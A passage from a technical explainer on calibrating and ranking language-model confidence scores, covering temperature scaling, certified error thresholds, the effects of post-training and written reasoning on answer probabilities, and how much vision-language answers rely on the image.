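A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and a temperature below 1 sharpens it. Applying the temperature requires the probability of every option. For a language model, the options are all the tokens in the vocabulary at each position, and commercial services don't return the full set of probabilities.

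Temperature scaling uses the correct options as labels. These are the true classes of the examples for a classifier, and usually the tokens of a reference answer for a language model. The best temperature minimises the average −log *p* of the correct options. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this is an easy problem with a single solution if the classifier makes at least one mistake on the labelled data. If it makes none, the best temperature is zero, which makes every prediction certain. This is dangerous when the sample was too small to include an error, and one remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1.

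Temperature scaling, a calibration method with one parameter, has been traced to the statistician David Cox, who used the idea in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated. It became popular for neural networks after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that it was often the most effective method for correcting their confidence.

| Method | What it adjusts | Labels | Effect on the order of answers |
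|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | The finished score | Answers graded right or wrong | None if *a* is positive |
| Isotonic regression | The finished score | Answers graded right or wrong | Creates ties |
| Temperature scaling | Every token distribution | Correct classes or reference tokens | Can change it |

### Why token temperature can reorder answers

Temperature scaling keeps the order of the options at any one position. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only method applying a linear formula to the raw scores that never changes a classifier's prediction. But selective prediction ranks answers to different questions against each other, and temperature scaling can change that ranking.

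Suppose the model replies to one question with token A, which has probability 0.50, while 500 alternatives have 0.001 each. It replies to another question with token B, which has probability 0.55, while a single alternative has the remaining 0.45.

| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.60 | A |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | B |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.53 | B |

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, which nearly eliminates A's 500 very unlikely alternatives but not B's one likely alternative. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability, so A's 500 alternatives together far outweigh A.

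For a whole answer, the score at temperature *T* is

$$\sum_t \log p_T(y_t) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_t \log p(y_t) - \sum_t \log \sum_v p(v)^{1/T}$$

where the probabilities on the right are those at a temperature of 1, each given the input and the earlier tokens. The first term is the ordinary sequence log-probability times a constant, so on its own it would keep the order. The second depends on how the model spread its probability over tokens it didn't write, so two answers with the same log-probability can end up with different scores.

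There is no general reason to expect the new order to be better or worse, since token A's rivals could be 500 spellings of the same correct answer or 500 different wrong ones. Anyone comparing log-probabilities between systems should therefore check that both recorded them at the same temperature.

### A test of fitted temperatures

A temperature fitted to reference tokens calibrates the model's predictions of the next token. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, tested whether it also calibrates the model's confidence in the meaning of an answer, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

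They used TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD, with about 60,000 questions from each to fit the temperature, 2,000 to choose between settings, and 2,000 for the final test. For each test question they sampled ten answers, grouped them by meaning, and computed the confidence in each group in seven ways. One of these takes the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities, adds up the means within a group, and divides by the sum for all ten answers. The system's final answer came from the group with the highest confidence.

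The table gives the results for Qwen with that measure. The calibration error is the adaptive version, and the AUROC is for the entropy over the groups:

| Questions | Temperature | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1.0 | 0.299 | 0.761 |
| TriviaQA | 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.833 |
| TriviaQA | 2.07 (fitted) | 0.066 | 0.865 |
| Natural Questions | 1.0 | 0.473 | 0.691 |
| Natural Questions | 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.752 |
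| Natural Questions | 2.41 (fitted) | 0.084 | 0.795 |
| SQuAD | 1.0 | 0.047 | 0.605 |
| SQuAD | 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.655 |
| SQuAD | 2.20 (fitted) | 0.060 | 0.704 |

The fitted temperature improved the AUROC on all three datasets. Applying a strictly increasing function to the final score could not have done this. On SQuAD, where the model was already well calibrated, the calibration error rose slightly while the AUROC improved by about 0.1.

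Calibration can also improve while AUROC gets worse. With Llama on Natural Questions and another of the seven measures, moving from a temperature of 0.5 to the fitted temperature cut the calibration error from 0.135 to 0.036 but lowered the AUROC from 0.739 to 0.709. A developer who looked only at calibration would have seen a clear improvement, although the score had become less useful for deciding which answers to withhold.

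More flexible methods did worse overall. One was a version of Platt scaling with two parameters for every token in the vocabulary, which can change how tokens rank at a position. Another used a small network to choose a separate temperature for each position. For Qwen on Natural Questions, with confidence measured by each group's share of the samples, the calibration error was 0.155 with a single fitted temperature and about 0.31 with either alternative. Lamb and colleagues think the small network overfitted to common filler words, because its error on the training data was close to zero.

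The fitted temperatures for Qwen were all above 1, which suggests that the model was overconfident and needed a flatter distribution. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 should have made it more overconfident, since samples agree more at low temperatures, but the calibration error on TriviaQA fell by almost half. The final answers also changed with the sampling temperature, because the system chose them from the samples, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large drop. I would want the result repeated before relying on the size of the gains.

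The experiment also provides little evidence about the plain log-probability of one greedy answer. Its scores came from ten samples, and the temperature affected both which texts the model generated and how the method scored them. Recomputing the log-probability of a fixed greedy answer at a new temperature may have a different effect.

### When one threshold covers several kinds of question

Calibration also matters when a system handles several kinds of question and the same score corresponds to different accuracy for each. Suppose a vision-language model reads values from 100 charts and names the objects in 100 photographs. It scores every chart answer 0.95 and every object name 0.70, but 60% of the chart answers are right, compared with 90% of the object names.

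If the system can show only half of its answers, a single threshold shows the chart answers and withholds the name answers, so 40% of what users see is wrong. Calibrating each group separately changes the scores to 0.60 for charts and 0.90 for names. The system then shows the name answers instead, and only 10% of them are wrong. The AUROC over all 200 answers rises from 0.30 to 0.70.

The rule about increasing maps still holds, because the system now uses two maps, one for each group. Each map keeps the order within its group, but together they can reverse the order of the two groups, which a single increasing map can't do. Isotonic regression on all 200 answers together would score every answer 0.75, which has no calibration error but is useless for selection.

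Calibrating by group requires enough labelled answers from each group and a way to identify which group a new question belongs to. Identifying the group is easy when questions about charts and photographs arrive through different parts of an application. It is harder for a general chatbot, where another model may have to sort the questions and will sometimes misclassify them.

The same problem comes up when a system sends questions to several models and compares their scores. A model that is generally more confident will have the highest score too often unless its developer calibrates each model separately.

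### Keeping to a stated error rate

A calibrated score makes it easy to set a threshold in advance. Suppose a wrong answer costs a company £20 and having a person check an answer costs £2. Checking saves money on average when the chance of an error is above 10%, so the system should send any answer with a score below 0.90 to a person. If the cost of checking doubles, the company can lower the threshold to 0.80 without labelling new data.

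But the scores are only as good as the data used to calibrate them, and a low average calibration error doesn't guarantee accuracy near the threshold. If the aim is to stay under one fixed error rate, it is more direct to leave the score uncalibrated and test thresholds on labelled answers, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did with photographs. When *m* answers pass a threshold and *k* of them are wrong, their upper limit on the true error rate is the *b* that solves

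$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors if the true rate is *b*. If the true rate were higher than the solution, that chance would be less than δ. With no errors and δ = 0.05, it takes 29 accepted answers to show that the rate is at most 10%, and 299 to show that it is at most 1%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv choose which thresholds to test by binary search, halving the range of candidates at each step. With 5,000 labelled examples, the search takes 13 steps, and each step uses δ/13 instead of δ to allow for the repeated attempts. On ImageNet, they counted a prediction as right if the true label was among the network's top five guesses. They guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% probability while the network answered almost 60% of the time.

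*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a general procedure. For each threshold, the procedure tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit α, and accepts the threshold only if the test rejects that hypothesis. Suppose 100 answers pass a threshold and the limit is 10%. If the true error rate were exactly 10%, the chance of four or fewer errors would be 2.4%, and the chance of five or fewer would be 5.8%. At δ = 0.05, the procedure therefore accepts the threshold if there are four errors but not if there are five.

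The simplest way to account for testing *N* thresholds is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each one at δ/*N*. With 100 thresholds, this raises the number of error-free answers needed for a 10% limit from 29 to 73. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this increase by using the full δ for every test. It starts with the threshold most likely to pass, usually a strict one, and loosens it step by step until a test fails. The order must not depend on the data used for testing.

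The drawback is that an early failure ends the search, even if a looser threshold would have passed. The strictest thresholds accept so few answers that they can fail the test after one mistake or even none. In an ImageNet test with a 15% error limit, Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore skipped thresholds that accepted the model's answers for fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images. Their method can also start from several points in the sequence if it divides δ among them.

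The final guarantee is

$$P(\text{selective risk} \le \alpha) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The probability in the guarantee is over the random choice of labelled data. The guarantee covers the error rate across all accepted answers, not the chance that a particular answer is wrong. It holds for any score, even a random one, but a score that ranks answers badly makes the system decline more questions or leaves it with no threshold that passes. Recalibrating the score with a strictly increasing map wouldn't help, because the same sets of answers would be tested.

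### How a change in the data breaks the guarantee

The guarantee holds only while new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. In the chart example, it can fail even if the model performs as before on each kind of question. If the system answers everything, its error rate is 25% with equal numbers of charts and photographs, but rises to 37% if charts later make up 90% of the questions.

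*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on multiple-choice questions with Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The scores included the log-probability of the chosen option. The same kind of binomial test set a single threshold for all questions. When the researchers changed the mix of question groups between calibration and testing, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

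To solve this, they test separate thresholds for groups of questions, arranged from broad to narrow, such as all questions, one subject, and the hard questions in that subject. The system first tries the threshold for a question's narrowest group. If that group has no certified threshold, or the question's score doesn't pass it, the system tries the next broader group. They test each threshold only on the questions that would reach it, because the easy ones may already have passed a narrower threshold.

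On the ARC Challenge set of school science questions, this method stayed within the limit in all 500 trials for Qwen and Llama, though a true failure rate of up to about 0.6% could also produce that result. Without the groups based on difficulty, the failure rate went back to 11%, the same as for the single threshold. The method also reduced the share of questions the two models answered by 22 to 37 percentage points compared with a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, the method either declined every question or, with Llama, let the error rate in one group slightly exceed the limit.

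Separate thresholds protect against a change in the mix of groups only if the model's performance within each group stays the same. A new prompt, a new model version or harder questions of the same kind can change that performance. In experiments by Salem and colleagues, changing the prompt broke the guarantee, and recalibrating on data with the new prompt restored it. Temperature scaling has the same limitation. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which accuracy and calibration got worse as the test data moved away from the training data.

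Some changes in the data do little damage. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) chose thresholds on LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers, and tested them on the biographies in FactScore. The trade-off between risk and coverage was worse on the biographies, but the error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets, especially the strict ones. These are averages over several models, so a single model could have missed its target by more. Because both sets ask for long factual text, the result is weak evidence about a larger change, such as from trivia to medical questions. A developer can check whether a threshold still works by grading a fresh sample of accepted answers from the new source. If the error limit is 10%, a hundred answers are enough to reveal a large increase.

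## How post-training and written reasoning change the signal

Post-training can also change a model's calibration. It turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction tuning, where the model learns to imitate example responses to requests. Reinforcement learning then makes responses that earn a high reward more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model that has learned which responses people prefer. With verifiable rewards, it comes from a program that checks, for example, the answer to a maths problem.

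Researchers have repeatedly found that post-training makes models overconfident. Overconfidence alone wouldn't harm selective prediction, which depends only on how the scores rank the answers, and there is much less evidence that post-training makes the ranking worse. Written reasoning is a bigger problem, because when a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer can lose most of its value for ranking.

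### Why predicting text favours calibrated probabilities

In text prediction, the training penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the logarithmic scoring rule, so the penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose a model can't tell ten questions apart, and the answer is A for seven of them and B for the other three. If it gives A a probability of *p* every time, its average penalty is

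$$L(p) = -0.7 \log p - 0.3 \log(1-p)$$

The penalty reaches its minimum of 0.61 at *p* = 0.7. It is 0.76 at 0.9 and 1.39 at 0.99.

Reward-based training has no such pressure. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, the average reward is

$$R(p) = 0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

The average reward keeps rising until *p* = 1. It would be 0.58 for a calibrated model and 0.70 for one that always answers A, so training pushes the model towards complete certainty in an answer that is wrong 30% of the time.

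The ranking may hold despite some of this change. Suppose A is right 90% of the time for another group of questions. Its probability there also rises towards 1. A threshold can still separate the two groups as long as that probability stays above the one in the first group, but not if both reach 1.

Multiple-choice questions are a convenient test of calibration because the whole answer is one token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reported that base models were well calibrated on such questions and that reinforcement learning made calibration worse. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report described the same pattern.

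In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied free-text answers. They sampled several answers to each question at a temperature of 1, used another language model to reduce each one to a short form, and took the share of the most common answer as the confidence. A model is calibrated over meanings if, for example, the most common answers with a 70% share are right 70% of the time.

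The paper's explanation starts from a model that is miscalibrated in this sense. Suppose the model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Its training penalty would fall if it gave less probability to every wording of its most likely answer on these questions. Training should already have made such an easy improvement. But the model writes one token at a time, so it can make this adjustment only if it can estimate, before the first token, how likely it is to end up with an answer that means "Paris".

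Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no improvement of this kind is left to make. They assume that training finds every improvement that is easy to learn, and support this assumption with proofs of weaker claims.

The theory implies that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect this of post-trained models, or of models that write out their reasoning, since it's hard to estimate the result of a calculation before doing it. The experiments covered models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, with answers in a single word, in a full sentence or after written reasoning. Only base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated.

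That result is about calibration and doesn't show how post-training affects ranking. Ielanskyi and colleagues found earlier that confidence scores beat a random score by less with base models than with other models, which gives some reason to doubt that post-training harms the ranking of short answers.

### Which stage causes the overconfidence

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attribute the loss of calibration to instruction tuning. They trained LLaMA-7B on Alpaca, a set of examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks, and on OpenAssistant, a set written by volunteers. They measured calibration on predicting ordinary text, completing the names of people and things in Wikipedia sentences, and answering multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU.

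Training on Alpaca harmed calibration the most, perhaps because its examples are so similar. Calibration generally got worse with each pass through the examples. With OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU after one pass than the original model, but its calibration then worsened quickly. Calibration suffered only slightly when the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

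Adding RLHF to the Alpaca model caused no significant further harm to its calibration. But Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the RLHF stage, and their results show that LoRA protects calibration. They also started from the model whose calibration instruction tuning had damaged most. The experiment therefore can't rule out that RLHF without LoRA harms calibration.

Other researchers attribute models' overconfidence to reinforcement learning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) summarises two of their explanations. One is that the reward models used in RLHF give confident responses higher scores whether or not they are correct. The other is that preference training concentrates probability on one response, leaving less for alternatives that may be right.

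Both stages probably worsen calibration. Instruction tuning still uses the logarithmic penalty, but on a small set of examples that the model sees several times. Once the model has nearly memorised them, it can reduce the penalty further by becoming almost certain, which would explain why calibration worsened with each pass. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked at Olmo2, an open model whose developers publish a copy after each stage of post-training. On TriviaQA, every copy was less well calibrated than the base model. However, each stage starts from the previous stage's copy, so later copies may have inherited their poor calibration from earlier ones.

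None of this work isolates ranking. Zhu and colleagues report calibration error and accuracy, and the Olmo2 comparison uses calibration plots.

### The chat format and a model's own answers

Post-trained models usually receive text in a chat template, which marks what the user wrote and what the assistant wrote. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of this template from that of the training by testing each post-trained model with and without it. They used MMLU and computed the expected calibration error from the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one:

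| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training added 0.131 to the error and the template added another 0.027. The error increased less for the larger model in each family. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with post-training and by about one more point with the template.

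In a second experiment, they showed each post-trained model a question with a possible answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's message, by 0.16 with P(True), 0.18 when the model stated a percentage, and 0.27 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". They therefore suggest putting a model's answer in the user's message before asking the model how confident it is.

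The models judged all four options, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost any general increase in confidence would have worsened calibration. Raising confidence equally for every answer would have left the ranking unchanged. The main measures were calibration error and the Brier score, which combines calibration and ranking, so they don't show how much the ranking changed. The suggested fix applies to P(True) and verbalised confidence but doesn't affect sequence log-probability, which is determined when the model first writes the answer.

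### Rewards for answers that a program can check

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration and ranking in Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode turned off, before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model had already been post-trained, so the experiment measures the effect of additional reinforcement learning, not the whole difference from a base model.

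The training method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same problem, eight in this case. It makes the responses that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. After about 120 training steps on maths problems, accuracy had risen on all five test sets, while the AUROC of the token-probability score had fallen on four:

| Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
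|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.7% | 90.4% | 0.743 | 0.726 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.5% | 42.5% | 0.750 | 0.736 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 29.2% | 0.796 | 0.742 |
| AMC 2023 | 63.2% | 76.1% | 0.832 | 0.850 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.4% | 63.9% | 0.759 | 0.693 |

The paper's summary says the average AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749, but the five values before training average 0.776, so the fall was about 0.03. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so its results are noisy. On three sets of programming problems, the AUROC rose after the same kind of training, for example from 0.659 to 0.788 on one version of LiveCodeBench. Together, these results are weak evidence that training with verifiable rewards damages ranking in general.

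During training, average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. The paper defines confidence as the product of the response's token probabilities, but that product would be close to zero for a full maths solution, so these values probably come from a length-normalised score or from the final answer alone. The average calibration error over the five sets still fell from 0.311 to 0.248, because higher accuracy narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

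The researchers also report a measure of overconfidence, a calibration error that counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 after training. By their formula, it can't be larger than the ordinary calibration error, but after training it is larger. They must have calculated it differently, so the size of the increase is hard to interpret.

Ma, Wen and colleagues argue that the overconfidence follows from the reward itself, because without an added incentive for variety, the best strategy is to give all the probability to a single correct response. But their proof shows only that this is one of the best strategies, since any division of probability among correct responses earns the same reward.

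Their second theoretical result is that if a model is overconfident and its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the training change that most improves accuracy conflicts with the one that most improves calibration. RLCR, a method that adds a calibration penalty to the reward, shows this conflict. It reduced the average calibration error to 0.139, but its accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 60.4% for ordinary GRPO.

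Their alternative, DCPO, has the model write a confidence value after its answer and trains the two parts separately. It rewards the solution tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for being close to a target that combines the correctness of that answer with the share of correct answers in its group. Accuracy was 60.8% and the calibration error was 0.128.

DCPO also improved the ranking. On AIME 2024, its verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.736 for token probabilities after ordinary GRPO. But DCPO replaces log-probability with verbalised confidence, and it requires retraining the model.

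### When the reasoning has already settled the answer

A model that reasons first writes a trace *r* and then a final answer *a*. The probability of the final answer's tokens is $p(a \mid x, r)$, which takes the trace as given. The model's overall probability for the answer to the question *x* is an average over all the traces it could have written:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

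Suppose a model reads a length from a picture of a ruler, and 60% of its reasoning traces conclude that the length is 3 inches while the other 40% conclude that it is 2 inches. Once a trace has ended with "so the length is 3 inches", the final answer "3" may have a probability of 0.99, and "2" may have the same probability after a trace that ends with 2 inches. The overall probabilities of the two answers are only about 0.60 and 0.40, because the probability of the final answer leaves out the uncertainty about which trace the model would write.

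Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested this on vision-language models in *The Cost of Reasoning*. They compared Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, the same model prompted to reason first, and a version trained to reason. The tests were Oxford-IIIT Pet (naming cat and dog breeds), OK-VQA (questions about photographs that require outside knowledge), MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level exam questions shown as images) and MathVista (maths with charts and diagrams).

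The table compares the probability of the final answer with agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one. The measure is the one Malinin and Gales used, on which 0 is useless and 1 is a perfect ranking:

| Questions | Score | No reasoning | Prompted reasoning | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | Probability | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Pet breeds | Agreement | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
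| OK-VQA | Probability | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| OK-VQA | Agreement | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | Probability | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | Agreement | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| MathVista | Probability | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| MathVista | Agreement | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

On MathVista, training the model to reason raised accuracy from 64% to 80% but left the probability of the final answer almost useless for finding the remaining errors. No strictly increasing recalibration of that probability could fix this, because it would keep the answers in the same order, and the ranking had become much worse. Gemma 3, InternVL3 and a larger Qwen model showed the same trends when prompted to reason.

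Without reasoning, the probability of one answer was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than agreement among ten answers on all four datasets, but with reasoning, agreement was better on all four. Welch and colleagues recommend agreement for models that reason and describe it as robust, though it lost about half its usefulness on pet breeds. Reasoning also slightly lowered accuracy on that task, so a developer may do better to turn reasoning off there and use the probability of one answer, which takes less compute.

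They tested whether the reasoning trace was inflating the answer's probability. On 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the model's answer appeared in its trace, they masked every mention of the answer there and recomputed the probability of the same final answer. The ranking measure rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Most of the lost signal therefore returned when the model could no longer copy the answer from its trace.

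Confidence was higher when the reasoning trace mentioned the answer more often, even among wrong answers. Trace length doesn't explain the inflation, because longer traces went with lower confidence.

Masking might itself work as a low-compute remedy, since it takes one more pass through the model instead of nine more answers. It would be hard to apply where the answer is a number that also appears in the working, and on MathVista even random masking badly damaged the ranking. Welch and colleagues use masking only to test their explanation. Their lower-compute alternative to agreement is a yes-or-no version of P(True), which worked well on MathVista with prompted reasoning (0.56) but reached only 0.29 with the model trained to reason.

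### Scoring the whole trace

One way to recover the missing uncertainty is to include the reasoning trace in the score. The sum of log-probabilities is a poor choice for such long texts, but their mean may still be useful. *Probability is Not Enough* tested the mean over the whole response with eight Qwen and Gemma models on maths problems, including the MATH-500 and AIME sets, and found an average AUROC of 0.74. So token probabilities still carry some information when models reason, although this study used different models and tasks from the vision-language experiment.

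The paper's own method, Divergent Token Confidence, looks for places where two models disagree. A second, usually smaller model reads the same trace, and the method compares the two models' probabilities for the next token at each position. It counts a token as divergent if the difference between the two distributions, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold for each model family with 100 training problems. Given the number of divergent tokens *m*, one version of the score is

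$$\text{confidence} = \bar{p}^{\,m+4}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average token probability over the trace. With an average of 0.90, a trace with no divergent tokens scores 0.66 and one with ten scores 0.23. Another version ignores the average and lowers the confidence by 0.09 for each divergent token, from 0.95 down to a minimum of 0.05.

The first version had an average AUROC of 0.81, and the count alone had 0.75. Some of the improvement may come from length, because longer traces have more places for the models to disagree and harder problems tend to need longer traces.

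The method also had a calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.39 for the mean log-probability, but this comparison is less informative because the researchers balanced every test set so that half the answers were wrong. On such a set, a score near 0.9 for every answer has an error of about 0.4, even if the model is right 85% of the time in practice.

The method can also score a model that returns only text, by having two outside models read its trace. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on four sets of contest problems, the first version had an average AUROC of 0.78. Asking DeepSeek to state its confidence along with its answer had a higher AUROC, 0.84, but average accuracy dropped from 57.5% to 51.5% because the request changed how the model worked through the problems. A developer could avoid this drop by asking for the confidence in a separate message after the answer.

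### Reading confidence from the base model

If the base model is better calibrated than the post-trained model, it can be used to score the post-trained model's answers, as in BaseCal. The simpler of BaseCal's two versions feeds the question and the finished answer to the base model and averages the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. This version needs no labels, but it requires running a second model of the same size.

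The second version avoids most of that computation. Tan, Yang and colleagues ran both models on the same answers and trained a linear map from the post-trained model's final internal state to the base model's. In use, the post-trained model still writes the answer, and the system applies this map and then the base model's output layer to get token probabilities.

These are the expected calibration errors for Llama 3.1 8B, with temperature scaling, which needs labelled answers, for comparison:

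| Questions | Post-trained model's own probabilities | Base model reads the answer | Linear map | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Across three model families, the first version reduced the error by an average of 43% compared with the best other method that needs no labels, and the linear map reduced it by 35%. The errors on Natural Questions and SQuAD are still large, so labelled answers are worth using when they are available.

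The base model's probabilities can be better calibrated than the post-trained model's without ranking the answers better, and on long reasoning they seem to rank them worse. In the maths experiments of *Probability is Not Enough*, the first version of BaseCal barely improved calibration, and its average AUROC was 0.62, well below the 0.74 for the post-trained model's own mean log-probability. One possible reason is that the base model also gives low probability to the assistant's style. An opening such as "Certainly" may be improbable under a base model whether or not the answer is right, and a long trace contains many such choices.

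*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also found that confidence from the base model did worse than agreement among sampled answers. This was true for all five Qwen3 models and all five question sets it tested, which included TriviaQA as well as maths. Agreement takes more computation but doesn't need a base model, which developers don't always publish. Qwen3-32B, for example, has no public base version.

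## When the answer describes an image

The wording of a question can raise the probability of a vision-language model's final answer, just as a reasoning trace can. If a user asks what colour the banana in a photograph is, the model can give "yellow" a high probability without using the photograph. Sequence log-probability combines the influence of the question and the image in one number, so you can't tell from a high score which of the two produced it.

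### How the image affects the token probabilities

Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers describing each one. A smaller network, often called a projector, converts these lists into the form the language model uses for tokens. The language model then reads the converted patches and the question as one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that still appears in many experiments, resizes each image to 336 by 336 pixels and uses patches 14 pixels wide, so an image takes up 576 positions in the sequence.

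The score is the same sum as for text, written $\log p(y \mid I, q)$ for an answer *y* to a question *q* about an image *I*. The language model is usually trained on a huge amount of text before it is trained on images, so it already gives some answers to a question much higher probability than others. The formula does not require the image to change those probabilities.

### Splitting the score into a question part and an image part

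Adding and subtracting the log-probability of the same answer without the image splits the score in two:

$$\log p(y \mid I, q) = \log p(y \mid q) + \log \frac{p(y \mid I, q)}{p(y \mid q)}$$

The first term on the right measures how probable the question alone makes the answer. The second is the answer's image reliance, which is positive if the image makes the answer more probable and negative if it makes it less probable. Here are three made-up answers:

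| Probability with the image | Probability without it | Log-probability with the image | Log-probability without it | Image reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.22 | −0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.51 | −2.30 | 1.79 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | −1.20 | −0.51 | −0.69 |

The answer at 0.80 has the highest score but barely depends on the image. The answer at 0.60 has a lower score and depends heavily on the image. The image lowers the probability of the answer at 0.30, though the model will still write it if no alternative has a higher probability.

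The split is exact, but $p(y \mid q)$ is hard to measure because it is an average over all the images that might come with the question. Researchers usually approximate it by running the model once with a blank image or with the image input set to zero. If the image is blank, the correct answer to "Is there a dog in the image?" is no, so a high probability for "no" doesn't show how likely the model finds that answer from the question alone.

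The results depend on what replaces the image. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between the two log-probabilities to steer a model's writing, and compares four ways of removing the image. A language model graded the resulting answers, with higher scores for better ones. Setting the image's numbers to zero scored 3.55, a learned placeholder 3.48, shuffling the patches 3.22 and random noise 3.15. With InstructBLIP, a model that passes the image through an extra set of learned vectors, setting the numbers to zero gave an image reliance of about zero throughout. A measured reliance of zero may therefore come from how the image was removed.

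An answer that relies little on the image can also be right. A model that calls a banana yellow without much use of the image will usually be correct, since most bananas in photographs are yellow. High reliance doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) gives the example of a picture with a lemon and an eggplant, where a model may call the lemon purple because it associates purple with eggplants. The image raises the probability of "purple", which is the wrong answer.

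The test for such mistakes used yes-or-no questions about details that often occur together, either in language or in images. Half of the correct answers were yes, so guessing would have scored 50%. On questions about the scene, such as the weather or the location, accuracy was 35% when the misleading association came from language and 33% when it came from images.

### How often the relevant part of the image makes no difference

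Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured image reliance by blurring only the part of the image that the question is about. For "Is there a spoon in the image?", one program finds the word "spoon", a second looks for a spoon in the picture, and a third traces its outline. The method blurs that region and compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after:

$$\text{VSI} = \sum_v p(v \mid I, q) \log \frac{p(v \mid I, q)}{p(v \mid I_{\text{blur}}, q)}$$

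VSI is the average image reliance over all the tokens the model could write next, calculated by blurring a region of the image instead of removing the whole image. If there are only two possible answers, VSI is 0.001 when blurring lowers the probability of one answer from 0.80 to 0.78, and 0.75 when it lowers it from 0.60 to 0.10.

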